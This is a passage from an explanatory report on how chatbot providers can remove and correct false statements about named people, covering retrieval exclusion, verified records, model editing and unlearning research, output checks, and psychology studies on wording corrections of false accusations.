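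If the falsehood comes from a retrieved page, the provider can exclude that page from the chatbot's search results within hours. Getting the page corrected, as happened with myvotega.com, takes longer but also helps people who use other search tools. Excluding a page is a poor remedy when the page is accurate and the model misread it. For example, excluding the article in which Turley denied the accusation would have hidden his defence from Bing's users.

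A verified record is a short entry about a person that the system retrieves only when a question concerns them. For Hood, it would contain his occupation and town, what he did in the affair, the court judgment that praised him, and the date someone last checked the entry. The system gives the record to the model along with any web pages it has found. A provider can keep thousands of these records because the system doesn't add them to unrelated chats.

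There is good evidence that models use facts supplied in this way. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on invented facts, most of which contradicted general knowledge. Without the fact in the prompt, the main model got 4% of the questions right. With it, the model got 91% right, under a lenient marking scheme that accepted any answer containing the fact.

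The remaining 9% matters if the statement is an accusation, so the claim filter should stay on. The record also does nothing if the system fails to retrieve it, for example when someone asks who went to prison over the bribes and the model supplies Hood's name unprompted. A politician would want to write their own record, so the facts in it should come from the complaint decision and its sources. The records also need protection because together they list people and the damaging false statements a chatbot has made about them.

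### How model editing works

The best-known method of model editing is ROME, published in 2022, which changes one fact at a time. MEMIT followed in 2023 and changes thousands at once.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and part of each layer behaves roughly like a lookup table. The model represents the subject of a sentence, such as "Brian Hood", as a list of numbers *k*, called the key. Multiplying the key by a grid of weights *W* gives another list, called the value, which influences what the model writes about the subject.

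To choose a layer, ROME's developers scrambled the subject's name inside the model and then restored the original numbers in one place at a time. Where a restoration brought back the original answer, they concluded that the layer mattered for recalling the fact. The method then searches for a new value *v*\* that makes the model give the desired answer, and changes the weights so that the old key leads to it:

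$$\hat{W} = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the model currently produces. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the method uses it to disturb them as little as possible. If you multiply the new weights by *k*, the fraction becomes 1 and the result is exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k′*, the output shifts by the same difference multiplied by

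$$\alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Much of what editing misses and damages depends on this number, α. It should be close to 1 when someone asks about Hood in another language, so that the correction carries over, and close to 0 when someone asks about a different person. Two men called Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle probably have very similar keys, so an edit meant for one would likely change answers about the other.

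MEMIT applies the same idea to a batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. The later AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that hardly affect the model's existing knowledge. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, caution that the layer these methods change may not be where the model stores the fact.

Editing also requires something to replace the false statement. That is easy to supply for a wrong date of birth, but much harder for ChatGPT's invented claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen committed murder, because there is no corresponding true fact. Researchers developed the methods above to replace one fact with another, not to make a model say that it has no information.

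### What happens to edits in realistic use

Early papers on model editing reported success rates near 100%, largely because of how they tested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice called teacher forcing, in which the tester gave the model the correct words so far at each step and checked only whether it got the next one right. The tester also stopped the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything false the model would have added.

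Yang and colleagues used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, making one edit at a time and letting the edited models write freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Some edited models repeated the right answer endlessly, and others contradicted it after giving it. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME had a success rate of 58.5%, which fell to 41.1% when the researchers rephrased the question.

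*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) found cases where an edited model gave the new fact and then went back to the old one in the same answer. An answer about someone falsely accused of a crime might first call him a whistleblower and then say he was sentenced to prison.

Facts implied by the corrected one are even harder to fix. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised ROME's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning by at least 15.5 percentage points. That nearly doubled it, so the improved version still answered only about a third of the questions correctly. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes performance on such tasks as still unsatisfactory despite several attempts to improve it. There is also some doubt about whether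 an edit teaches the model anything. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), edited models often gave the new answer even when an added negation reversed the question's meaning. This suggests that the edit had linked the name to certain words, whatever the question.

Verma and colleagues tested whether edits made in English carry over to other languages. The table shows their results for AlphaEdit on the model Llama-3.1-8B. These results use a generous measure, which counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.

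| Language of the question | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| English | 97% |
| German | 90% |
| Hindi | 59% |
| Chinese | 58% |
| Urdu | 54% |

α shows part of the reason. Between English and German it reached about 0.4 in the best layer, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. A provider that edits a model in English should therefore test the result in every language people are likely to use when asking about the person.

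Edits also interfere with one another. After 1,000 successive edits, Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of 9.3% for all methods except a simple form of further training, which reached 40.5%. A large provider might receive 1,000 valid complaints in a short time.

Worse, the usual tests may not reveal the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits and then asked about facts that nobody had edited, each time supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy was 59% before editing and 45% after MEMIT. With a carefully tuned form of further training, accuracy fell to 47%, but the model's score on a standard knowledge test didn't change. This was a stress test, since ordinary searches seldom return such a mix, but it suggests that heavy editing could make a model worse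 at using verified records. For three of the five combinations of model and method, scores on the knowledge test fell to the level of random guessing, while the edits still looked 100% successful.

Later training can also undo an edit, so an edit that worked before a model was updated can't safely be assumed to work afterward. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then trained them on unrelated tasks, in 254 configurations. In one of the worst cases, on Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits dropped from 93% to 50%. On an older model, GPT-J, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits stayed almost unchanged, at 99%, after one kind of further training, but dropped to 85% after another.

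All these tests used open models with at most about 8 billion weights. The leading chatbots use much larger models, which may retain edits better. Still, given these results, it is hard to recommend editing as the only protection against a serious accusation.

### Whether unlearning removes a fact

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a given text more probable. The simplest kind of unlearning adjusts them to make the unwanted text less probable, while normal training on other material is meant to preserve everything else. Newer methods train the model to refuse, or use the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write. One run takes hours or days, depending on the model.

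Most tests measure how well a model unlearns something true that it memorised in training. A fabrication has no source text, so engineers would have to train against false answers the model produced. The results below may therefore apply better to conflations and repeated falsehoods than to fabrications.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from a small Llama model. They counted a fact as forgotten only if none of many rewordings of a question brought it out. After they used a common method called NPO (negative preference optimization) with an older training dataset, direct questions, such as how long after launch the shuttle broke apart, could still bring out 16% of the facts. Reversed questions, such as one that gave the time and asked for the shuttle, could still bring out 92%. In Hood's case,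 the reversed question would be "Who went to prison over the bribes?"

The same training also damaged related knowledge. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about other aspects of the shuttle, and the six methods tested reduced this to between 0% and 16%. Most of the resulting models couldn't even identify which letter repeats first in the word "Challenger". Training a model to stop repeating a false conviction could likewise remove what it knows about the rest of the person's life.

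Methods that only suppress an answer also don't control what the model writes instead. When Peleg and colleagues had models unlearn sensitive facts about a real celebrity, some produced gibberish and others made up new damaging claims about her. A provider that used this approach to remove one invented crime might replace it with another, so it is much safer to make the model refuse.

When the training set covered reversed questions and facts close to the boundary, NPO left 12% of the Challenger facts accessible by any route, down from 96%. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to refuse, left none accessible and kept nearly all the other knowledge they tested.

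Other tests show that the results depend on the question asked. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is on. In the paper's own experiments on three models, one method cut a model's accuracy on direct questions by 80% but had no effect on questions that required reasoning backwards from something untrue.

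Facts that a model has unlearned can also return through search. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, removed facts about public figures from a small Qwen model and scored how closely its answers matched the removed facts. Unlearning lowered the score from 57.7 to 44.6. Giving the model search tools raised the score to 68.6, higher than before the unlearning. Extra training against looking up the removed facts lowered it to 47.5. Search is unlikely to bring back a claim the model made up entirely, because no page contains it, but it can easily bring back a conflation or a false claim from a web page.

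Compressing a model can also restore content it was trained to forget. To save memory, companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits each, which leaves only 16 possible levels. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning typically changes each weight of an 8-billion-weight model by around a millionth, while the levels are more than 800 times as far apart. Most weights therefore round to the same level as before, and the forgotten content returns. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that 4-bit compression restored forgotten content, while 8-bit compression did no harm. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a newer method that keeps much of its effect at 4 bits. Tests of unlearning should therefore include the compressed version that users get.

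Complaints also keep arriving. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that a series of unlearning requests degraded a model more than the same requests did separately, and that the damage grew with each round. According to *ICCU* (2026), updating a model for every request is impractical, so providers would have to collect requests and process them periodically. The person harmed would need other protection in the meantime. *FIT to Forget* (2026) adds that attackers could submit repeated deletion requests to degrade the model. It also describes a system called CURaTE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, detects questions related to earlier requests and declines to answer them. Its developers present it as unlearning, but it works much like a filter.

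### Retraining

O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the further training noyb requested for Holmen would be hard to do if many people asked for it. They trained a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then tested it on the earlier ones. When the training text for each fact repeated one statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. How well the model retained an early fact depended mostly on how the researchers had trained it on the later ones, so a careless correction for one person could undo earlier corrections for other people, even if those were done carefully.

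They also found that a model can fail to answer questions about a fact without losing the information. When a model got every question about an earlier fact wrong, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training. By the same logic, if a model doesn't repeat a statement during testing, this shows only that it has stopped making the statement under the tested conditions, and some of the statement may remain in the weights.

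Training a new model from scratch lets the provider leave out false pages and merged biographies. This takes months and is far too expensive to do for one complaint, but providers release new models anyway, so removing a bad source from the next training set adds little expense. Removing sources won't prevent fabrications, since a model can generate a false claim of a conviction that no page mentions. A new model also lacks the edits and unlearning applied to the old one, though filters and verified records remain in place because they are outside the model. The provider should repeat the recurrence test on each new version.

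### Checking sources before the answer appears

All these fixes start after someone has found a false statement. A provider could prevent some of the harm by checking damaging statements before users see them.

Such a check has four steps. Software splits the draft answer into separate claims and picks out those that would harm a named person if they were false. It then finds the passage the answer cites for each of these claims. A second model decides whether the passage supports the claim and concerns the same person. If the passage fails either test, the system removes the claim or rewrites the answer. *AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (2025) describes a similar system for writing historical biographies, with seven AI agents that find and correct errors, including unsupported statements, during the writing.

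*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every generated statement about a person be traceable to a source or labelled as unsupported. That is sensible for a date of birth, but readers will still see an accusation if it is labelled, so the system should leave out unsupported accusations.

The check has to test whether the source asserts the claim, because a source that denies the claim also mentions it. Conflation of different people is harder to catch. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* and *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) both describe false answers built from accurate statements. A check that takes one sentence at a time would approve every sentence in such an answer, so the check has to compare ages, places and occupations across all the sources and confirm that they fit one person.

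Good measurements of how many true statements about people such a check would block are lacking, but an invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 damaging statements about named people, of which 300 are false. A check that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones would have these effects:

| | Before the check | Stopped | Shown to users |
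|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| True statements | 9,700 | 485 | 9,215 |

The share of false statements that users see falls from 3% to about 0.3%, but the check blocks more true statements than false ones. Most people would probably accept that for accusations against private individuals. For a minister's voting record or criminal convictions, it would be a serious loss, and showing the user the source would be better. Lowering the rate of wrong rejections to 1% would reduce the number of true statements blocked to 97, so engineers should work as hard on reducing wrong rejections as on catching falsehoods.

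### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer from memory about people it has little information on, which prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. In the Washington Post's test, 48% of the voter guides named no congressional district. If those guides would have been wrong as often as the others (22%), leaving out the district prevented a wrong answer in about 11% of all guides and withheld a right one in about 37%. The share of right answers withheld was probably lower, because the chatbots may have left out the district where they were more likely to be wrong.

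If models were barred from answering from memory about little-known people, users would lose at most the answers in which the model recognises the person. Li and Shi put that share at 40% for an ordinary working researcher, and some of those answers presumably contain errors. Where search is available, users would get much of the information back from retrieved pages.

A narrower rule would withhold even less. The model could describe a dentist's practice from memory, but mention crimes, abuse or professional misconduct only when it has retrieved a reliable source about that particular dentist. However, a patient who asks whether the dentist has lost their licence may get no answer if the model's search tool can't access the official register. The model should then name the register and say that it couldn't check it, so that the patient doesn't assume the dentist has a clean record.

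### Two men called Battle

Bing, for example, attributed Jeffrey Leon Battle's prison sentence to Jeffery Battle, an aerospace lecturer. On the first day, engineers would add a claim filter for "the aerospace lecturer Jeffery Battle went to prison". A name filter would instead remove the lecturer's own biography and, if it allowed for misspellings, accurate reports about Jeffrey Leon Battle.

They would then look for the cause by running the same questions with search on and off and reading the pages that Bing retrieved.

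| What the engineers find | Cause | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|
| The error appears only with search on, and each page is about one man | The summarising step merges them | Group pages by person before summarising |
| One retrieved page already mixes the two men | A false source | Exclude the page and write to its owner |
| The error also appears with search off | The weights | A verified record that distinguishes the men |
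| Exactly the same text appears every time, even after the other fixes | A stored summary | Delete it and generate a new one |

The first row is the most likely because Bing wrote its summary from search results. The system would group the pages by comparing middle names, dates and occupations. It should leave out any page with too little detail to match it to either man. When a user types only "Jeffrey Battle", the chatbot can ask which man they mean, as ChatGPT did for David Mayer once the block was gone.

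If the error comes from the model's weights, editing and unlearning are both risky. The two men's names are almost the same, so an edit meant for one may also affect what the model says about the other. Unlearning the conviction would remove a true fact about Jeffrey Leon Battle. A verified record can distinguish the two men without changing either biography.

The final test has to include questions about both men. If Bing stopped mentioning the prison sentence altogether, it would pass every question about the lecturer, but it would no longer give an accurate account of a terrorism case.

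## Wording a correction so that readers stop relying on the falsehood

Fixing Bing does not help people who have already read the false claim that Jeffery Battle, the aerospace lecturer, went to prison. They need a correction, but they may still rely on the claim to some extent even after reading and believing the correction. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with invented news stories, and their results give some guidance on what a correction should contain.

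### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment on the continued influence effect uses a news story about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used it in the best-known study of the effect in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers repeated that experiment online with the same text in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2018).

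Participants read 15 short messages about a fire, one at a time. In the sixth, they read that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, which suggests that careless storage caused the fire. Some participants learn from the thirteenth that the closet was empty. Some of these people then read evidence of arson, which gives them a different cause. Afterwards everyone answers questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?" Many people who read the correction still mention the gas cylinders, even though most can recall that the police withdrew the claim.

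In the 1994 study, the bare correction made no significant difference to how often people used the false claim, while the arson explanation reduced it substantially. The repeat study's results were less clear. Among 78 people who typed their own answers, both corrections helped, but it was unclear which was better. Among 75 people who divided points between listed answers, only the correction with the arson explanation produced a significant reduction.

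Walter and Tukachinsky's 2019 meta-analysis found that corrections reduce the influence of a false claim but don't fully erase it. According to *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), they also found that a correction's success depends on how coherent it is, whether it fits the reader's worldview, how often people had seen the claim, the timing, and the credibility of the source.

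Results vary so much from story to story that an average across studies is a poor forecast for any one falsehood. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) had 158 people read either the warehouse fire story or one with the same structure about a van crash, which an early report blamed on a drunk driver. Among those who read a corrected version of the fire story, between 50% and 81%, depending on the correction's wording, acknowledged the correction but still used the false claim at least once. For the van crash, the figure was between 18% and 25%. The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

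### Why retracted claims linger

The usual explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event, in which the gas cylinders account for the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire. A correction that takes away the cylinders without offering another cause leaves these things unexplained. Readers may then prefer the false account because it is complete.

Another possible explanation is that readers remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. Swire-Thompson (2022) describes belief regression, in which people drift back towards a belief after a correction, as a robust finding whose mechanism is still unknown.

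Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) argue in *The Implications of Corrections* that people expect a speaker to mention only things that are true and relevant. When a source asserts something and then denies it, people wonder why the source mentioned it, and may conclude that it was at least partly true.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, directly tested the idea of an incompletely revised mental model. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had closed because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later read that there was no evidence against the company. The researchers asked participants how they understood the situation after each statement. A source's credibility affected final judgments largely by changing that understanding, and only if participants knew who the source was before they read the statement. If the effect were purely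 a matter of recall, learning about the source afterwards should also have made a difference.

One of Connor Desai and Reimers's 2018 experiments is hard to explain this way. Some of the 157 participants read only the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty. They had no false account to revise, yet they mentioned the paint and cylinders about as often as the other participants did, probably because they remembered the words and forgot the denial. Both mechanisms may well operate, and if so, a correction should offer an alternative explanation and be easy to remember.

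### False accusations against people

Retracting an accusation might work better than retracting a claim about what caused a fire, because a fire must have a cause, while nobody needs a reason why a man did not commit a crime. Some experiments suggest that this is true.

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, gave participants a list of things a fictitious university student had supposedly done. Most were unremarkable, such as playing social tennis. Some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of these later read a retraction. The retracted claim had no detectable effect on how they rated his character or predicted his behaviour, even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. However, tentative evidence suggested that the claim affected how they rated his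 face, so a less conscious bad impression may have survived.

*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three similar experiments with about 300 Americans in each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from people who knew him. A third of the participants read only harmless statements. The others read that John had done something bad, followed by a detail that fitted the accusation, such as a visit to the vet to treat his dog's head injury. Half of this second group then read an explicit retraction. At the end, everyone rated John's likeability on a 7-point scale.

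| What John supposedly did | Loss of likeability without a retraction | Loss after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 (significant) |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | 0.69 | None |

Questions testing whether participants still relied on the accusation showed the same pattern. Only the claim about the dog had a statistically significant effect after the retraction, but about a fifth of the damage remained for both that claim and the one about the affair. Mickelberg and colleagues' own tests couldn't rule out a small lasting effect in the other two experiments. Combining all three experiments was also inconclusive, giving a standardised effect on likeability of −0.13 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.09).

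The evidence of lasting damage is stronger for politicians. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reported three experiments in which discredited negative claims continued to affect attitudes, even when they were corrected immediately. In one, as Mickelberg and colleagues describe it, participants read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and then learned that this was false. They still rated him lower than people who had never seen the claim did, but only if he belonged to the party they opposed.

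Thorson calls these lasting effects "belief echoes". In her dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, she explains that some are emotional, because an accusation makes a stronger impression than its correction. Others come from deliberate reasoning, when a reader accepts that the claim is false but thinks it makes other bad things about the candidate more likely. Even a perfectly clear correction might not prevent that, because the reader understands it and still draws the wrong conclusion.

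In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) found that false accusations did lasting damage without an opposing party. They showed mock social media posts about fictional candidates to 437 Americans, and repeated the experiment with another 517. Each participant saw some candidates with no accusation against them, some with an accusation, and some with an accusation that a second post refuted with facts.

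Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those nobody had accused. The effect size, d, was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. This is the average difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varies between people, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect fell to 0.27 after about half an hour and was still 0.27 two days later. The refutations helped a great deal. Compared with ratings from before the posts, an unrefuted accusation lowered a candidate's score by about 1.3 on this measure, and a refuted one by a little under 0.4.

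The damage remained when the researchers counted only cases in which participants later recognised exactly which posts they had seen, so it didn't depend on people forgetting the refutation. People who said they relied on intuition were more susceptible, as were younger people and those with less knowledge of digital media.

### Why the results differ

A retracted claim may persist when it fits what the reader already believes. A voter who distrusts the other party will easily believe that its candidate took dirty money. Similarly, Mickelberg and three colleagues found in an earlier study that a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect how people judged a patient. John belonged to no particular group, so readers had no stereotype for the accusation to fit.

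This can't be the whole explanation. The student's name suggested a stereotype but made no difference. The posts in Cohen and colleagues' study contained few party cues, and participants' political orientation didn't affect the result, although people may distrust politicians in general.

The timing of the ratings may also matter. Mickelberg and colleagues found no lasting effect in four earlier experiments in which participants rated John repeatedly as they read. Rating someone repeatedly tends to make people give more weight to the latest information, here the retraction. The 2025 experiments tested this idea by having participants rate John only at the end, but two of the three still showed no significant effect.

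A simpler explanation is that the effect is real but usually small, so experiments with 100 people in each group will detect it only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues had a better chance of detecting it because they compared each person's ratings of different candidates, which removes much of the variation between people. This explanation also fits the finding that the affair and the dog-kicking left the same proportion of damage.

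Fictitious strangers are an imperfect substitute for real people. John's readers had no reason to care about him, and they saw a message labelled "RETRACTION" within minutes. Someone who reads a false answer about a real person may see the correction weeks later, and may have repeated the accusation to others by then. People who know the person well have plenty of other evidence. A job applicant may be worst off, if the prospective employer knows nothing else about them. Cohen and colleagues' participants were less likely to vote for a cleared candidate than for one whom nobody had accused, and an employer choosing between two equally good applicants might do the same.

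### Explaining what really happened

Bush and colleagues tested how the wording of a correction affects how well it works. They gave 116 students different versions of the warehouse story and counted how often the students' answers to nine questions relied on the paint and gas.

| What the story told readers | Average number of answers that relied on the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing about paint or gas | 0.70 |
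| Correction: a delivery of paint and gas never arrived because of a strike | 1.74 |
| Correction: the closet contained coffee and soda cans | 1.85 |
| Correction: the closet was empty | 2.16 |
| Correction: the closet was empty, and there had never been paint or gas anywhere on the premises | 3.16 |
| The false claim, with no correction | 4.05 |

The two corrections that explained the mistake did significantly better than the two denials without an explanation, taken together. Most of that difference comes from the emphatic denial, so explaining the mistake may work only slightly better than simply saying "the closet was empty". The emphatic denial did worse than the simple one, and although that difference was only marginally significant, there is no sign here that emphasis helps. A provider should probably write "this is false" rather than "this is completely and utterly false", which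 might make readers wonder why the provider is so insistent.

Not every explanation helps. In a larger experiment with 365 people, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) compared a plain correction with one that blamed an honest error and one that blamed a deliberate lie. All three cut the use of the false claim to roughly a third of its uncorrected level, and the researchers found no evidence that either explanation improved on the plain correction. The explanation a provider is most likely to give, that its AI made a mistake, may therefore not make a correction more effective.

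The difference may be how concrete the explanation is. Coffee cans in a closet are a physical fact that explains how someone could have thought there was paint there. Readers who are told "The investigator made a mistake" learn only that something went wrong. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that a physical explanation of why a claim is wrong might work better than a social one about misunderstanding or deceit. No experiment has yet settled this, but a provider loses little by including the concrete fact if it has one.

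The explanation can be short. *You don’t have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) compared narrative corrections with plain factual ones and found that a correction doesn't need a narrative to be effective. A complaints officer can correct the record without describing the harmed person's ordeal, though the person may want to describe it in a reply.

Flattering errors also need careful correction. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), in *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, found a "punishment effect" when positive information about a politician is discredited. If a chatbot invents a bravery medal for a candidate, voters who learn the truth may hold it against the candidate. The correction should therefore say that the chatbot, not the candidate, made the claim.

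### Whether to repeat the falsehood

Many people once thought that mentioning the false claim in a correction was risky, because repetition makes a claim familiar and familiar claims seem more true. They also worried about the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to remove. Nyhan and Reifler reported this effect in 2010 among readers whose politics inclined them towards the false claim.

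Later tests have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019) tested thousands of people on dozens of divisive issues and found that corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts. Ecker and coauthors (2020) tested whether a correction can backfire by making a false claim familiar to readers who had not seen it before. They found substantial evidence against this, because these readers held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

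Corrections also work on falsehoods that are already circulating. In the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign, Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight experiments on such claims (*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, 2022). Coppock and the same coauthors (2023) report that seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, while a fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. The effect of the fact-checks faded with time but didn't disappear.

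However, the corrections in those experiments had minuscule effects on attitudes, which matter more than factual beliefs to someone whose reputation is at stake. A voter may accept that a candidate took no bribe and still not like the candidate any better. A provider that asks readers only whether they still believe the accusation could therefore overestimate how much its correction helped.

*Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* cites research in which retractions that restated the false claim worked better than ones that didn't. Some earlier studies found the opposite. The difference may come from timing, because the studies that favoured restating the claim left a delay between the claim and the correction. After a delay, restating the claim reminds readers what the correction is about. Corrections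 of chatbot answers will nearly always come after a delay.

It therefore makes sense to state the accusation once, in plain words and next to the denial. A notice that "an earlier answer about Mr Battle contained an inaccuracy" is too vague to correct anything, and readers may imagine something worse. Other research found no backfire, but in the warehouse study, readers who saw only the correction still talked about gas cylinders. That is enough reason not to send a correction about a private person to people who never saw the accusation.

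### Who should speak, and when

Hey and colleagues attributed the claim about the waterworks, and its retraction, either to credible journalists or to bloggers with little credibility. A credible source made the claim more influential and the retraction more effective, but only when readers learned the source before reading the statement. A correction should therefore name its source at the start, as in "Court records show that…", rather than only in a link at the end.

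A provider that has just published a falsehood may not be a very credible source for the correction. It can make the correction more credible by citing a court, a professional register or a newspaper, provided that source establishes the fact. In a disputed case, citing an authority for more than it has decided would create a new error.

Correcting a falsehood quickly means fewer people will act on it, but Thorson's results show that even an immediate correction can leave some damage. One correction may not be enough, since beliefs tend to drift back toward the falsehood. If a user who saw the false answer asks about the same person a month later, the chatbot should give the correct fact again and not assume the user remembers it.

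Warnings have similar limits. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) note that false claims can have a lasting effect even on people warned in advance that such claims persist. Hey and colleagues' results suggest that a warning about the source should come before the claim, while the reader is still forming an impression. Once a user has read a specific answer, it is too late for such a warning, so a correction is more useful.

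### Corrections from a chatbot

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports the closest experiment on correcting a chatbot's own errors. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

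| Who corrected the error | Average fall in belief, on a 7-point scale | Trust in Drew afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The differences in belief were not statistically significant, but the differences in trust between Drew's own correction and the other two were. Some participants took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry thought Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

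For the person harmed, this means it may not matter much who delivers the correction, as long as the reader receives it. But a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in a group of about 35 people, and a myth about spinach is much less upsetting than an accusation of murder. The corrections were also short discussions in which the chatbot asked for the user's reasoning and then challenged it with evidence, so a one-line notice might be less effective.

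The provider has more to gain from the choice, because a chatbot that corrects itself keeps more of its users' trust. That isn't entirely good for the public, since people who trust Drew more after a correction may also be more likely to believe its next false statement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI can correct particular false beliefs without making people better at spotting others later. A user whom ChatGPT has corrected about Brian Hood may therefore be no better at spotting the next fabrication.

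A chatbot should also keep to the facts in question. In the 2025 crowdsourced study, participants discussed policy with a chatbot that used only factual information but framed it around particular values. Some participants whose existing views conflicted with those values became more committed to their views. When a chatbot tells a hostile voter that a politician took no bribe, it should not add that the politician is an honest public servant, because that invites an argument about the politician's character.

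### General disclaimers

Chatbots commonly display a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This notice can't replace a correction because it doesn't identify the false sentence or supply the true fact, and it also appears beside accurate answers.

The experiments on source credibility suggest indirectly that a disclaimer could weaken the effect of a false accusation if it makes users trust the chatbot less before they read an answer. It probably wouldn't eliminate the effect, because even a source with little credibility had some lasting influence in Hey and colleagues' earlier experiments. People who see the same disclaimer every day may also stop noticing it.

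A disclaimer could even weaken the provider's own corrections. If ChatGPT states that Hood was never charged, above a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, a suspicious reader has reason to doubt the correction too. This is another reason to cite an outside authority, such as the court judgment that praised Hood's conduct.

### A bare and a full correction

A provider that wanted to correct Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle could simply write:

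> An earlier summary stated that Jeffery Battle had received an eighteen-year prison sentence. This was false.

Provided that the court records confirm each point, a fuller version might be:

> Court records show that Jeffrey Leon Battle received the eighteen-year prison sentence. He is not Jeffery Battle, the aerospace lecturer and Air Force veteran. Our system confused the two men because their names are similar, and wrongly added the sentence to the lecturer's biography. The lecturer had no part in that case.

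The bare correction doesn't explain where the false claim came from. An eighteen-year sentence is so specific that readers may suspect the claim has some basis. If they search for the name and the prison sentence, they will find reliable reports that a man called Battle did go to prison for eighteen years, and the correction will then look like a mistake or a cover-up.

With the fuller version, readers know in advance what they will find and why it doesn't concern the lecturer. They can move the conviction to the other man instead of leaving a gap in their picture of events. They also learn why anyone mentioned prison at all, which is the question Bush and colleagues raised. The fuller version also addresses Thorson's suspicious reader, because if the accusation came from a confusion of names, it is no evidence that the lecturer has done anything else wrong.

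None of the experiments described here tested a correction that attributes the falsehood to mistaken identity, so its advantage is inferred from the other results. Connor Desai and Reimers's findings suggest caution because "our system confused the two men" also explains the falsehood as an error. The useful part of the correction is probably that the other man exists, which readers can check. If there is room for only one sentence, it should be about him rather than the system.

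Other kinds of error need a different fact.

| Person | Question that "this was false" leaves open | Fact that answers it |
|---|---|---|
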